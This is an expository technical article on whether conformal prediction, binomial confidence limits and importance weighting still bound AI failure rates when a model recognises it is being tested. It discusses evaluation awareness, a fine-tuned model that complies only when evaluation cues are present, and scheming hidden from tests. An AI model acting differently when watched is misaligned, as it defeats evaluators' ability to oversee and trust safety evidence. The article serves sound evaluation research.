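# Do distribution-free evaluation guarantees survive when the evaluated model reacts to being tested?

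## What does a distribution-free guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

A distribution-free guarantee is a bound on how often a system will err that holds for any distribution of the data and a finite number of test cases, provided the test cases and later cases come from a common source. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, gives each prediction a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Binomial confidence limits, which are much older, turn a count of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. Both methods appeal to people who evaluate AI systems because neither needs a theory of how the model works. But both need the test to be a fair sample of what comes later, and AI systems can strain that condition in unusual ways. A model may recognise that it is being tested. Its developers may train it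 on the test items or adjust it until the reported scores improve. Once people use the model, it may also change the data it later receives.

The fair-sample condition is usually called exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable when every order of the same cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent (an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely). Daily temperatures from January to July are not exchangeable, because their order carries information. A guarantee about a future case requires that case to be exchangeable with the test cases. With 99 test cases, making them exchangeable with each other is easy, but the guarantee also requires the hundredth case, which comes from ordinary use after release (deployment), to be exchangeable with them.

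### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, starts with any trained model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the following recipe for an image classifier, a network that assigns a probability to each label in a list.

1. Take the trained classifier and leave it alone from here on.
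2. Choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the answer y fits the input x. A common choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. (The name misleads a little: a high conformity score means a poor fit.)
3. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training. This is the calibration set. Compute the conformity score of each case with its true label, sort the scores, and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number.
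4. For a new input, output every label whose conformity score does not exceed the threshold.

Coverage is the probability that this prediction set contains the true answer. The theorem guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α for any error rate α the user picks.

The proof is short, and reacting models cause trouble at one step of it. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the conformity scores of the calibration cases, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the future case paired with its true answer, which is still unknown. We assume that no two scores are equal, since ties can only raise coverage. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable and the same fixed function scores each of them, so the n + 1 scores are also exchangeable. Every ordering of the scores is therefore equally likely, and the future score is among the k lowest with probability exactly k/(n + 1). When it is, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so it lies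 below the kth smallest calibration score, which is the threshold. The prediction set therefore contains the true answer with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k in step 3.

The argument does not depend on the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the model. Even a useless model gets valid prediction sets, but they are large. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the conformity scores are random noise, the procedure outputs a random sample of labels big enough to reach the target coverage.

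With n = 99 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 conformity scores. The future score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those are under the threshold, so coverage is exactly 90%. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 15%.

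The "+ 1" in the formula counts the future case, and it matters most in small samples. With 100 calibration cases, the naive choice of the 90th smallest score gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target. The formula selects the 91st, which gives 90.1%. With eight cases, k is nine but there is no ninth score, so the procedure returns the set of all possible answers.

The 90% is an average over draws of the calibration set, so the coverage from any particular set may be lower. For independent cases and continuous scores, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the coverage from a single calibration set. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is about three percentage points, so about 6% of calibration sets give a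 true coverage below 85%. The 90% is also an average over different kinds of cases, so it can be met with 95% coverage on the easy four fifths of the inputs and only 70% on the hard fifth.

### From prediction sets to failure rates

In most AI evaluations, an evaluator runs a model on a set of prompts and counts the wrong or harmful responses, without using prediction sets. The evaluator then wants to know how high the true rate of such responses could be. Many evaluators long reported only the count or percentage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to report the statistical uncertainty in these figures.

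Suppose that n trials are independent and that each fails with the same unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced a clean run less than one time in twenty:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000 the limit is 0.0998%, and the rule of three, which approximates it as 3/n, gives 0.1%. When failures do occur, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the exact limit. Its one-sided upper limit is the failure rate at which a count no higher than the observed one has a 5% chance. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%. When the sample contains no harmful response, the interval's lower end is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so a clean run cannot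 show that a model is capable of harm at some small positive rate.

Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to published safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely cited test set, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and bringing that chance under 5% takes 2,995 prompts. Smaller samples give much higher limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for testing AI evaluators, reports no false alarms among 20 independent components, so the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 13.9%.

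The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Benchmark writers often produce prompts from templates, and a model that refuses one paraphrase will tend to refuse the next. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between responses within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 1,580 independent ones. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide, but there is no doubt that this correlation reduces the effective sample size.

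An evaluation can also count the wrong unit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four flagged prompts out of 328, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. Those figures give a rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is what a user would experience.

An evaluator also has to specify the population that the trials sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The limit of 0.1% after 3,000 clean trials is a claim about the wider population, so it assumes the prompts were drawn at random from that population.

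Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit that also covers graded losses, such as a harm rating between 0 and 1. For n independent losses in that range, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this probability to 5% with n = 3,000 gives t = 0.022. After a run with no failures, the Hoeffding limit is therefore 2.2%, more than twenty times the binomial limit, because the inequality allows for the most variable losses possible and doesn't use the fact that rare failures vary little.

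### Risk control and total variation distance

Conformal risk control joins the two lines of thought. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a system with an adjustable setting λ, where a higher value means more caution, and a loss between 0 and some maximum B that never rises as λ rises. In one of their examples a system lists the objects in a photograph, and the loss is the share of the objects really present that the list omits. The rule is to pick the smallest λ for which

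n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term treats the future case as if it had the worst possible loss. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on that case is then at most α, by much the same shuffling argument as before. With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the calibration losses may add up to at most 9. If every loss is a hit or a miss, this allows nine misses among 99, which puts the threshold back at the 90th smallest conformity score. On photographs with 80 classes of object, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.96%, against a target of 10%. The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with λ. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, meaning roughly that no single case has much influence on the chosen setting.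 A stricter form of risk control keeps the expected loss below α with high probability over the draw of the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates obtain it by testing each candidate setting with Hoeffding's inequality.

All of this concerns one source of cases. To compare two sources, statisticians often use the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

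TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Suppose that 70% of test prompts concern programming, 20% medicine and 10% law, while in deployment the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. The probability that a prompt concerns law differs by 20 percentage points between testing and deployment. No other event defined by these topics has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no case in common. Because a failure is also an event, the failure rates in testing and deployment can differ by at most the distance, as long as both distributions describe the whole case, including the model's response.

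### Distribution-free does not mean assumption-free

A "distribution-free" guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it does make two other assumptions. First, the model must be a fixed function. The rule that maps an input to a response (or to probabilities over responses, if the model answers partly at random) must be chosen without using the calibration set and must not change afterwards. Second, the future case must come from the same source as the test cases, or from one that differs in a known way that importance weights can correct. The rank proof uses both assumptions at the step where it infers exchangeable scores from exchangeable cases.

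In the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the simplest justification for split conformal prediction assumes that the training data are independent of the calibration and future cases. It is enough, however, for the calibration and future cases to be exchangeable with each other given the training data. A model that keeps learning after calibration can violate this condition without anyone intending it. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested two procedures for monitoring models that adapt to their data stream, and found that neither kept its nominal guarantee on real streams because the scores were dependent.

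The requirement of a common source fails more often, and for ordinary reasons. Developers of jailbreak detectors, which flag prompts written to get round a model's safety training, usually set the alarm threshold on a collection of harmless prompts so that false alarms stay within a budget. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that the threshold is specific to that collection, and that curated prompts can differ considerably from what real users type. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports an experiment on synthetic data in six groups with different base rates. Certified error budgets failed when calibration used three of the groups and testing used the other three. Comparison with a random mix of all six, using the same formulas, traced the failure to the broken common-source assumption. The damage was smaller on forensics data, where holding three generators of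 fakes out of calibration raised violations of a 20% budget under the Clopper–Pearson rule only from 0% to 6% of splits.

In a hypothetical case constructed by Kaur, all the harm lies in one region of inputs that the test almost never samples but that makes up nearly all of deployment. The test finds no harm and its confidence limit is correct for the test distribution, yet the deployed system fails almost every time. Without an assumption that links the test and deployment distributions, a clean test places no upper limit on harm in deployment. Real test sets look different from real traffic. By a standard measure of word overlap, prompts from two leading safety benchmarks resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled a sample of 9,089 user queries. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and such benchmarks may be more like what attackers send.

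### Four reactions

In those examples, the mismatch has causes outside the test and the model. With AI systems, it can also arise because the model responds to the test or because the test was designed in response to the model.

The model may react to being tested. Evaluators have long assumed that a model behaves in deployment as it does in tests, but *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) argues that findings from the past two years undermine part of this assumption. A model's ability to tell tests from deployment is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model changes its behaviour as a result. Some developers now acknowledge that it limits their own safety evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, accepts that evaluation results may not predict behaviour in deployment if a model is sufficiently aware.

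Developers may react to testing through the training data. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) describes the classical approach as trusting a fresh test set, drawn independently from the distribution of interest and unavailable to the training process. It argues that this trust is increasingly hard to justify for models trained on most of the internet. Even a careful developer who excludes the benchmark may include the sources of its questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which gives guidance from ten governments' AI evaluation bodies, lists such contamination among the risks to check before choosing a test.

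Talwar notes that a hidden test set can leak through repeated measurement even if nobody sees its items, because every reported score reveals a little information about it. An exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a simple example. Someone runs two finished models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the lower error, and computes the conformal threshold from the same cases. The coverage guarantee holds for either model taken alone, but not for the one selected this way, because the calibration cases influenced the selection and the future case did not.

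Finally, releasing a model may change the data it receives. Fraudsters soon change their methods after a bank installs a fraud filter, and people who learn what a chatbot refuses will rephrase their requests. Statisticians call this a performative shift, meaning a change in the data caused by a system that was fitted or certified on earlier data.

| Reaction | How it works | Assumption that breaks |
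|---|---|---|
| The model recognises the test | Test prompts carry cues that ordinary requests lack, and the response depends on the cues | Common source: test cases and deployment cases are not exchangeable |
| Developers train on the items | Test items or their answers are in the training data | Fixed function: the model is not independent of the calibration set |
| Developers tune to reported scores | Test results decide which version of the model goes out | Fixed function: the calibration set helped to choose the model |
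| Deployment changes the incoming data | Users, customers and attackers adapt to the released system | Common source: future cases come from a distribution that the system helped to shape |

Recognition of the test can be treated as a failure of either assumption, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole prompt, including incidental cues, the model is a fixed function whose inputs come from different distributions in testing and deployment. If the input is only the task, the two distributions may be identical, but the function changes between testing and deployment. Both descriptions are correct, but the total variation distance between test and deployment inputs can be close to one under the first and zero under the second, so anyone who reports a distance has to say which definition of the input it uses.

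## Can importance weighting correct for a model that behaves differently in tests?

When test cases and later cases come from different sources, the usual correction is to count some test cases more than others. In the earlier example, law prompts made up 10% of the test and 30% of deployment, so each law prompt in the test should count three times. This factor is the importance weight, also called the likelihood ratio. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that conformal prediction keeps its coverage guarantee when the conformity scores are weighted this way. The correction works well for a mismatch in topics, but it usually fails for a model that recognises tests, however the evaluator defines the input.

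### Weighted conformal prediction

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the test and q(x) its probability in deployment. The importance weight is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x).

For the earlier mix of topics, the weights are 50/70, or 0.71, for programming, 1 for medicine and 3 for law.

Ordinary split conformal prediction gives each of the n + 1 cases, including the future one, an equal share of 1/(n + 1). The weighted version replaces these with unequal shares:

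share of case i = w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(xₙ₊₁)]

The threshold is the conformity score at which the calibration cases' shares, added up from the lowest score, first reach 1 − α. The future case's share is assigned a score of infinity because its true answer is not yet known. This share has the same role as the "+ 1" in the unweighted formula. If the calibration cases' shares total less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. With 100 calibration cases in the topic mix above, the weights add up to 100, and a future law question brings the total to 103. Each calibration law case then has a share of 2.9%, and each programming case has 0.7%.

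To see why this works, imagine that someone lays out all n + 1 cases without saying which one is the future case. Under exchangeability, each is equally likely to be it. Here, the probability of the arrangement in which case i is the future one is

q(xᵢ) × [p(xⱼ) multiplied over all the other cases] × [p(yⱼ | xⱼ) multiplied over all cases].

Since q(xᵢ) = w(xᵢ)p(xᵢ), this is w(xᵢ) times a factor that is the same for every i. The chance that case i is the future one is therefore its share of the total weight, and the future score falls at or below the weighted quantile of all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. Replacing the unknown future score with infinity can only raise the threshold, so the guarantee holds. Tibshirani and colleagues call the property behind this result weighted exchangeability, meaning that the joint density is a product of one weight function per case and a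 function that doesn't depend on the order of the cases. Because this property allows some dependence between cases, later work could extend it to systems that choose their own inputs by a known rule.

The derivation requires two conditions. The first is overlap, which means that every kind of input found in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test. Otherwise, the weight has a zero in its denominator. The second is that the relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), must be the same in testing and deployment, so that it cancels. A shift that meets this second condition is called a covariate shift. If the relation also changed, the correct weight would include the extra factor q(y | x)/p(y | x). Estimating that factor requires labelled outcomes from deployment, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

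When both conditions hold, weighting restores the intended coverage. Tibshirani and colleagues tested it on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a shift they had built into the data. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted 90% intervals covered only 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Those intervals used the true weights, which an evaluator would rarely have. An evaluator can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs and using its odds, which requires deployment inputs but not their labels. Average coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%.

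The same weights correct a failure rate. In an AI evaluation, the outcome y is often whether the response fails. If the model fails on 1% of programming prompts, 2% of medical ones and 6% of legal ones, the unweighted failure rate on the test is 1.7%. Weighting each prompt gives 2.7%, the correct rate for deployment.

### Does the test cue belong to the input?

Suppose every test prompt carries a cue, such as a contrived scenario, that no deployment prompt carries. On the same tasks, the model fails 5% of the time with the cue and 25% without it.

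If the evaluator counts the cue as part of the input, test and deployment prompts don't overlap at all. Every test prompt has a weight of zero, and computing a weight for any deployment prompt would require dividing by zero. A better estimator can't fix this, because the test data would look the same whether the model failed on every deployment prompt or on none. Any estimate of the deployment failure rate is therefore off by at least 50 percentage points in one of those two cases.

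A classifier that separates test prompts perfectly from deployment prompts produces infinite odds. The usual remedy is to clip its probabilities, but this can hide the problem. Tibshirani and colleagues had to clip even with the aerofoil data, because one of their classifiers gave a probability of exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. They kept its output between 0.01 and 0.99. With the same clipping here, and equal numbers of test and deployment prompts to train on, each test prompt gets a weight of about 0.01 and each deployment prompt a weight of 99. Weighted conformal prediction with 1,000 calibration cases then puts 91% of the total weight at infinity and returns every possible answer, which is valid but useless. A weighted failure rate is more dangerous, because the test prompts' equal weights cancel when they are normalised and leave the "corrected" rate at the raw 5%. Checking the average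 weight over the test inputs catches the error, since true weights average 1 and these average about 0.01.

Suppose the evaluator leaves out the cue and counts only the task as input. If the mix of tasks is the same in testing and deployment, every weight is 1 and the weighted estimate of the failure rate is again 5%. That estimate is wrong for deployment, where the same task leads to failure 25% of the time, because the relation between input and outcome has changed. No diagnostic shows a problem, and no classifier can tell the two sets of tasks apart.

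An experiment with AI agents shows a milder version of this failure. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, used logs of an agent's past runs to predict how much harm it would do under a new gate, a filter that stops or refuses risky commands. Their method assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the change. When they announced the gate in the agent's prompt, the predictions no longer matched live runs. Their general rule is that results carry over only for cues the agent has met in testing.

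That rule also bounds the failure rate when the test covers only some of the cues seen in deployment. Suppose that 70% of deployment requests carry only cues that the test covered, and that failures on these add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The failure rate on the other 30% is unknown, so the overall rate lies somewhere between 0.2% and 30.2%. More tests with the familiar cues would make the 0.2-point estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the 30-point uncertainty from the other requests.

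In principle, an evaluator who knew exactly which cues affect the model's response could include only those in the input and safely leave out the rest. But tests and deployment are likely to differ on those cues, and the evaluator still needs overlap on them.

### What partial overlap costs

In practice, some test prompts look natural. Suppose that 1% of test prompts and 99% of deployment prompts look natural, and that the model's behaviour depends only on the task and on whether the prompt looks natural. The weights are 0.99/0.01 = 99 for natural prompts and 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01, for artificial ones. Both conditions hold, so the guarantee is valid, but it needs far more test prompts to be as precise as it would be without weighting.

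The usual measure of the expense is the effective sample size, a rule of thumb for how many unweighted cases the weighted sample is worth:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

A typical set of 1,000 test prompts contains 10 natural ones and 990 artificial ones. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 98,000, so the effective sample size is 10.2. For the topic mix it would be 686. In the aerofoil experiment, unweighted prediction with a calibration set reduced to the effective sample size had almost the same spread of coverage as weighted prediction, so the rule of thumb worked well there. But the effective sample size can't be used to check whether overlap holds. The clipped weights in the earlier example were all equal, so the effective sample size was 1,000 even though the test contained no information about deployment.

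The other 990 tests, which use artificial prompts, have no influence on the conformal threshold. With α = 0.1 and a natural future prompt, the total weight is 1,099, so the calibration cases up to the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 989. Each natural prompt weighs 99 and all the artificial prompts together weigh only 10, so leaving out even one natural prompt would bring the weight below 989. The threshold is therefore the highest conformity score among the ten natural prompts. About one test set in three contains eight natural prompts or fewer, and then the threshold is infinite.

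The same problem affects limits on failure rates. If the model passes all 1,000 tests, the unweighted 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%. But nearly all deployment prompts resemble the ten natural prompts in the test set, and those ten alone give an upper limit of 26%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would require 1,000 natural prompts, or 100,000 tests if only one in every 100 is natural.

How much of this cost could a better method avoid? Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, studied the coverage that a user gets from the one calibration set actually drawn, and found that part of the cost is unavoidable. It depends on the chi-squared divergence χ², which equals the average squared weight over the test distribution minus one. Whatever rule sets the threshold, there are conformity scores for which coverage misses its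 target by an amount of order

√[(1 + χ²) α(1 − α) / n].

In the example, 1 + χ² is 98, so the mismatch itself reduces the value of 1,000 tests to that of about ten. The largest weight matters much less. In an example from Pournaderi, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of later cases. Its members have a weight of about 21, but χ² is only 0.2, and 1,000 cases are still worth more than 800. Correcting for a group that is rare in tests therefore loses little information if the group stays fairly rare in deployment, but much more if it makes up nearly all of deployment, as natural-looking prompts do. The later *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the error of the weighted distribution of scores shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate if and only if χ² is finite.

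The problem is worse when natural prompts are so rare that the test may miss them all. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a trigger that occurs in a share a of test prompts and a share b of deployment prompts, and that changes the average loss by L. For any estimator based on n random tests, there is a model for which the expected error is at least (bL/4)(1 − a)ⁿ. If the trigger is a natural prompt, and natural prompts make up one in 10,000 test prompts and 99% of deployment prompts, the bound is 22 percentage points for L = 1 and n = 1,000. If they make up one in 100 test prompts, the bound is practically zero. It counts only the chance of missing every natural prompt, so it understates the difficulty of the example above.

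This can happen without a single obvious cue. Suppose a prompt has 30 independent features, each present in 60% of test prompts and 40% of deployment prompts. Each feature alone is only weak evidence of a test. The average squared weight is about 1.17 for one feature, but the averages multiply across independent features, reaching about 100 for all 30. A thousand test prompts therefore again provide about as much information as ten prompts drawn from deployment.

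Researchers who study cause and effect without experiments also face this problem. They compare people who received a treatment with people who did not, and must adjust for the differences between the groups. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that adjusting for more characteristics makes it more plausible that no hidden difference remains, but makes overlap harder to satisfy. They also prove that strict overlap, which keeps the chance of treatment away from 0 and 1, limits the average imbalance between the groups more tightly as the number of characteristics grows. In AI evaluation, the treatment is being tested, and the characteristics are everything in the prompt that a model could pick up on. Long prompts have many of these, so an evaluator who adjusts for them all can count on overlap only if test prompts,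 on average, already resemble deployment prompts in almost every respect.

### One test set for many deployments

Unlike researchers who must use existing data, evaluators can choose the test prompts. If half the test prompts in the example looked natural, the weights would be 1.98 and 0.02, and 1,000 tests would have an effective sample size of 510. The same test would work equally well for a second deployment in which only 1% of prompts look natural.

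Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out how far this idea goes. They consider k environments with known distributions p₁, …, p_k and look for one test distribution q that covers them all. The chi-squared radius V is the largest of the divergences χ²(pᵢ‖q), with q chosen to make this largest value as small as possible. For the pair of deployments just described, V is 0.96. To estimate the failure rate in every environment to within ε, with a probability δ of any error larger than that, it is enough to run a number of tests of order

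(1 + V) log(k/δ) / ε².

The protocol draws prompts from q and multiplies each observed loss by pᵢ(x)/q(x). The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in environment i, and the variance of each product is at most 1 + V. To keep a few huge weights from distorting the estimate, the evaluator splits the tests into blocks and takes the median of the block averages. The number of tests needed depends on the number of environments only through its logarithm. If the environments have no inputs in common, however, the evaluator needs on the order of k/ε² tests, as if each environment were tested separately. Wu and colleagues also prove that the number of tests must depend on V for any protocol that samples from a fixed q, as long as no weight is extremely large.

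This helps an evaluator who worries about languages, customer groups or topics, but it assumes that the model is fixed and that the evaluator knows the environments and can draw prompts from them. A model that reacts to tests makes the second assumption harder to meet. If the evaluator writes 500 prompts to look natural and the model still recognises them as tests, they are not draws from the deployment environment, and the weight of 1.98 on each is wrong.

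### The Evaluation Differential

When weighting can't remove the difference between testing and deployment, the alternative is to measure it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, separate the task from the context in which the model receives it, meaning the system prompt, the format, the available tools and any other cues. They take one set of tasks and present it in test-like contexts and in deployment-like contexts. The Evaluation Differential (ED) of a behaviour is

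ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is its rate in the test-like contexts and P_D its rate in the deployment-like ones. A negative ED for a harmful behaviour means that the model does more harm in deployment than in the test. Each behaviour has its own ED, so a model may have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic. The scoring rule must treat the same response alike in both contexts. Otherwise a grader that is stricter with test transcripts would produce an ED by itself.

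Vishwarupe and colleagues define ED as a shift in responses on the same task, which distinguishes it from an ordinary shift in inputs. This definition leaves the test cue out of the input, so the cue's effect appears as a change in the response to the same input. They take no position on why the response changes, and a model that schemes can have the same ED as one that has merely learned a different style for exam-like prompts.

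ED cannot be determined from a pooled score, meaning one average over all contexts, because two models with different EDs can have the same score. Suppose half the contexts in an evaluation are test-like and half are deployment-like. Model A shows the behaviour every time in the test-like contexts and never in the others. Model B shows it half the time in every context. Both have an expected pooled score of 50%, but A has an ED of 1 and B has an ED of 0. Averaging over more runs doesn't help distinguish them.

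When an evaluation mixes test-like and deployment-like contexts, the pooled score doesn't determine the deployment rate P_D. If a share λ of the contexts is test-like, the score equals λP_T + (1 − λ)P_D, which is one equation with two unknowns. With λ = 0.5 and a pooled score of 5%, for example, P_D can be anything from 0% to 10%. Reporting the two kinds of context separately solves this. In most evaluations, though, every context is test-like, so λ is 1 and the score carries no information about P_D.

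Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model can condition its behaviour on signs of evaluation, passing a finite test shows only that it belongs to the class of models that comply under the test's conditions. Members of this class may behave very differently elsewhere. To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with ordinary supervised training. The resulting model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of evaluation and behaved differently when equivalent prompts lacked them. The experiment shows that such models are easy to make, but not how often they arise by accident.

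### Which claims survive

Vishwarupe and colleagues work through a hypothetical threshold claim. A test finds scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in deployment is below 10%. Separate evidence suggests that the test suppresses scheming and that ED is about −20 points. Then

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% + 20% = 25%,

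and the claim is false by a wide margin although the test seemed to support it. The break-even point is an ED of −5 points, the measured rate minus the limit. Anything more negative reverses the verdict.

Other kinds of claim are less fragile. Vishwarupe and colleagues sort them into four classes by how a known or suspected ED affects them.

| Class | Kind of claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
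| ED-stable | "The model can write a working exploit", or a one-sided limit when the sign of ED is favourable | The claim stands, but the exploit says nothing about how often this happens in deployment |
| ED-degraded | "The model deceives users in 5% of conversations" | A plausible range, or a one-sided limit if the sign of ED is known |
| ED-inverted | "The rate is below 10%", when ED is more negative than the measured rate minus the limit | A statement about test conditions only |
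| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate ED | A provisional claim, until someone finds the missing evidence |

When a model behaves differently in tests, claims that it can do something remain the most reliable, because one observed success is enough to support them. Safety cases rest mostly on claims that a behaviour is rare, and these are the least reliable, particularly for behaviours such as deception that a model can suppress when it recognises a test.

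Knowing only the sign of ED is useful. If the test makes the harmful behaviour more likely than ordinary use does, as a set of aggressive attacks might, then ED is positive and the upper limit from the test is also an upper limit for deployment, so 3,000 clean trials still give an upper limit of 0.1% without weights. If ED is negative, the test rate is a lower limit. A measured 5% then refutes a claim that the deployment rate is below 3% but can't establish that it is below 10%.

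A bound on the size of ED restores an upper limit, but a higher one. If the deployment rate exceeds the test rate by at most 3 percentage points, the limit after 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to 3.1%, and almost all of it comes from the assumed bound. For rare failures, a bound on the ratio of the two rates is more attractive. *Sensitivity analysis*, the statistical study of how much hidden differences could change a conclusion, often uses such bounds, and *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) describes a form of weighted conformal prediction for likelihood ratios known only to lie within given limits. In a common version, the probability of any outcome given the input changes by a factor of at most Γ. With Γ = 3, the limit of 0.1% becomes 0.3%. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) bounds the average change instead, because a limit on the largest change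 can be too cautious in practice.

However, a limit on the ratio can also be far too optimistic for a model that reacts to tests. Whatever the value of Γ, the limit implies that a behaviour with zero probability in tests also has zero probability in deployment. This excludes by assumption a model that sometimes misbehaves, but never when it recognises a test, which is the kind the evaluator most needs to rule out. A bound on the difference in percentage points allows for such a model, but somebody has to justify the number chosen.

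The most direct justification is an estimate of ED from replaying the same tasks in deployment-like contexts. If the true rates are 5% and 25%, a thousand independent runs in each context are enough to estimate the difference to within about three points. Building the deployment-like contexts is harder. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend trying several versions, since deployment is rarely uniform, and treating the claim as undetermined if no version is defensible. Some tasks exist only as tests and have no natural counterpart to replay. If the model recognises the replays as tests too, both samples measure its test behaviour, so the estimated ED will be close to zero however large the true ED is.

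## How wrong can the guarantee be, and can more testing reveal the error?

An evaluator who cannot measure ED can still ask how much harm an unknown mismatch between testing and deployment could do. Statistical upper bounds limit that harm to a distance between test scores and deployment scores, and lower bounds limit what any number of tests can reveal about that distance.

### How much coverage a mismatch can cost

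Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a coverage bound that doesn't require exchangeable data. Their conformity score is the residual, the absolute difference between the true answer and the model's prediction. Let R be the list of all n + 1 residuals, with the future case in last place, and let Rⁱ be the list after the future case and calibration case i have swapped places. The evaluator gives each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, and the future case has a weight of 1. If w̃ᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, then

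coverage ≥ 1 − α − [w̃₁ TV(R, R¹) + … + w̃ₙ TV(R, Rⁿ)].

The evaluator has to fix these weights before seeing the data. Unlike importance weights, they don't have to be correct for the bound to hold, although a poor choice makes the bound weak. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change the distribution of the data, so every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee.

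The proof extends the shuffling argument for ordinary conformal prediction. In any list of residuals, those above the weighted 1 − α quantile carry at most α of the total weight. If we pick a place in the list at random, in proportion to its weight, it holds one of these large residuals with probability at most α. We then swap the future case with the case in that place. If the swap leaves the distribution of the list unchanged, the future residual also exceeds the quantile with probability at most α. Otherwise, swapping with case i raises this probability by at most TV(R, Rⁱ), and averaging over the random choice of place gives the bound.

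Fixed weights work well against gradual drift. Suppose the cases are independent and each step of age adds at most 0.0001 to a case's distance from the future case. With 2,000 equally weighted calibration cases, the bound allows coverage to fall by about 20 percentage points. If the weights instead shrink by 1% per step of age, it allows a drop of only two points. Barber and colleagues tried such weights on two and a half years of Australian electricity data with a 90% coverage target, and average coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.0%.

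An abrupt change is harder to handle. If the distribution changed k steps ago and has been stable since, the same weights limit the loss to 0.99ᵏ. That limit is 5% after 300 steps, but 100% when k is zero. For a model that distinguishes tests from deployment, k is zero, because the change comes between the last calibration case and the first future one. All the calibration cases are then equally far from deployment, so weighting some more than others does not help.

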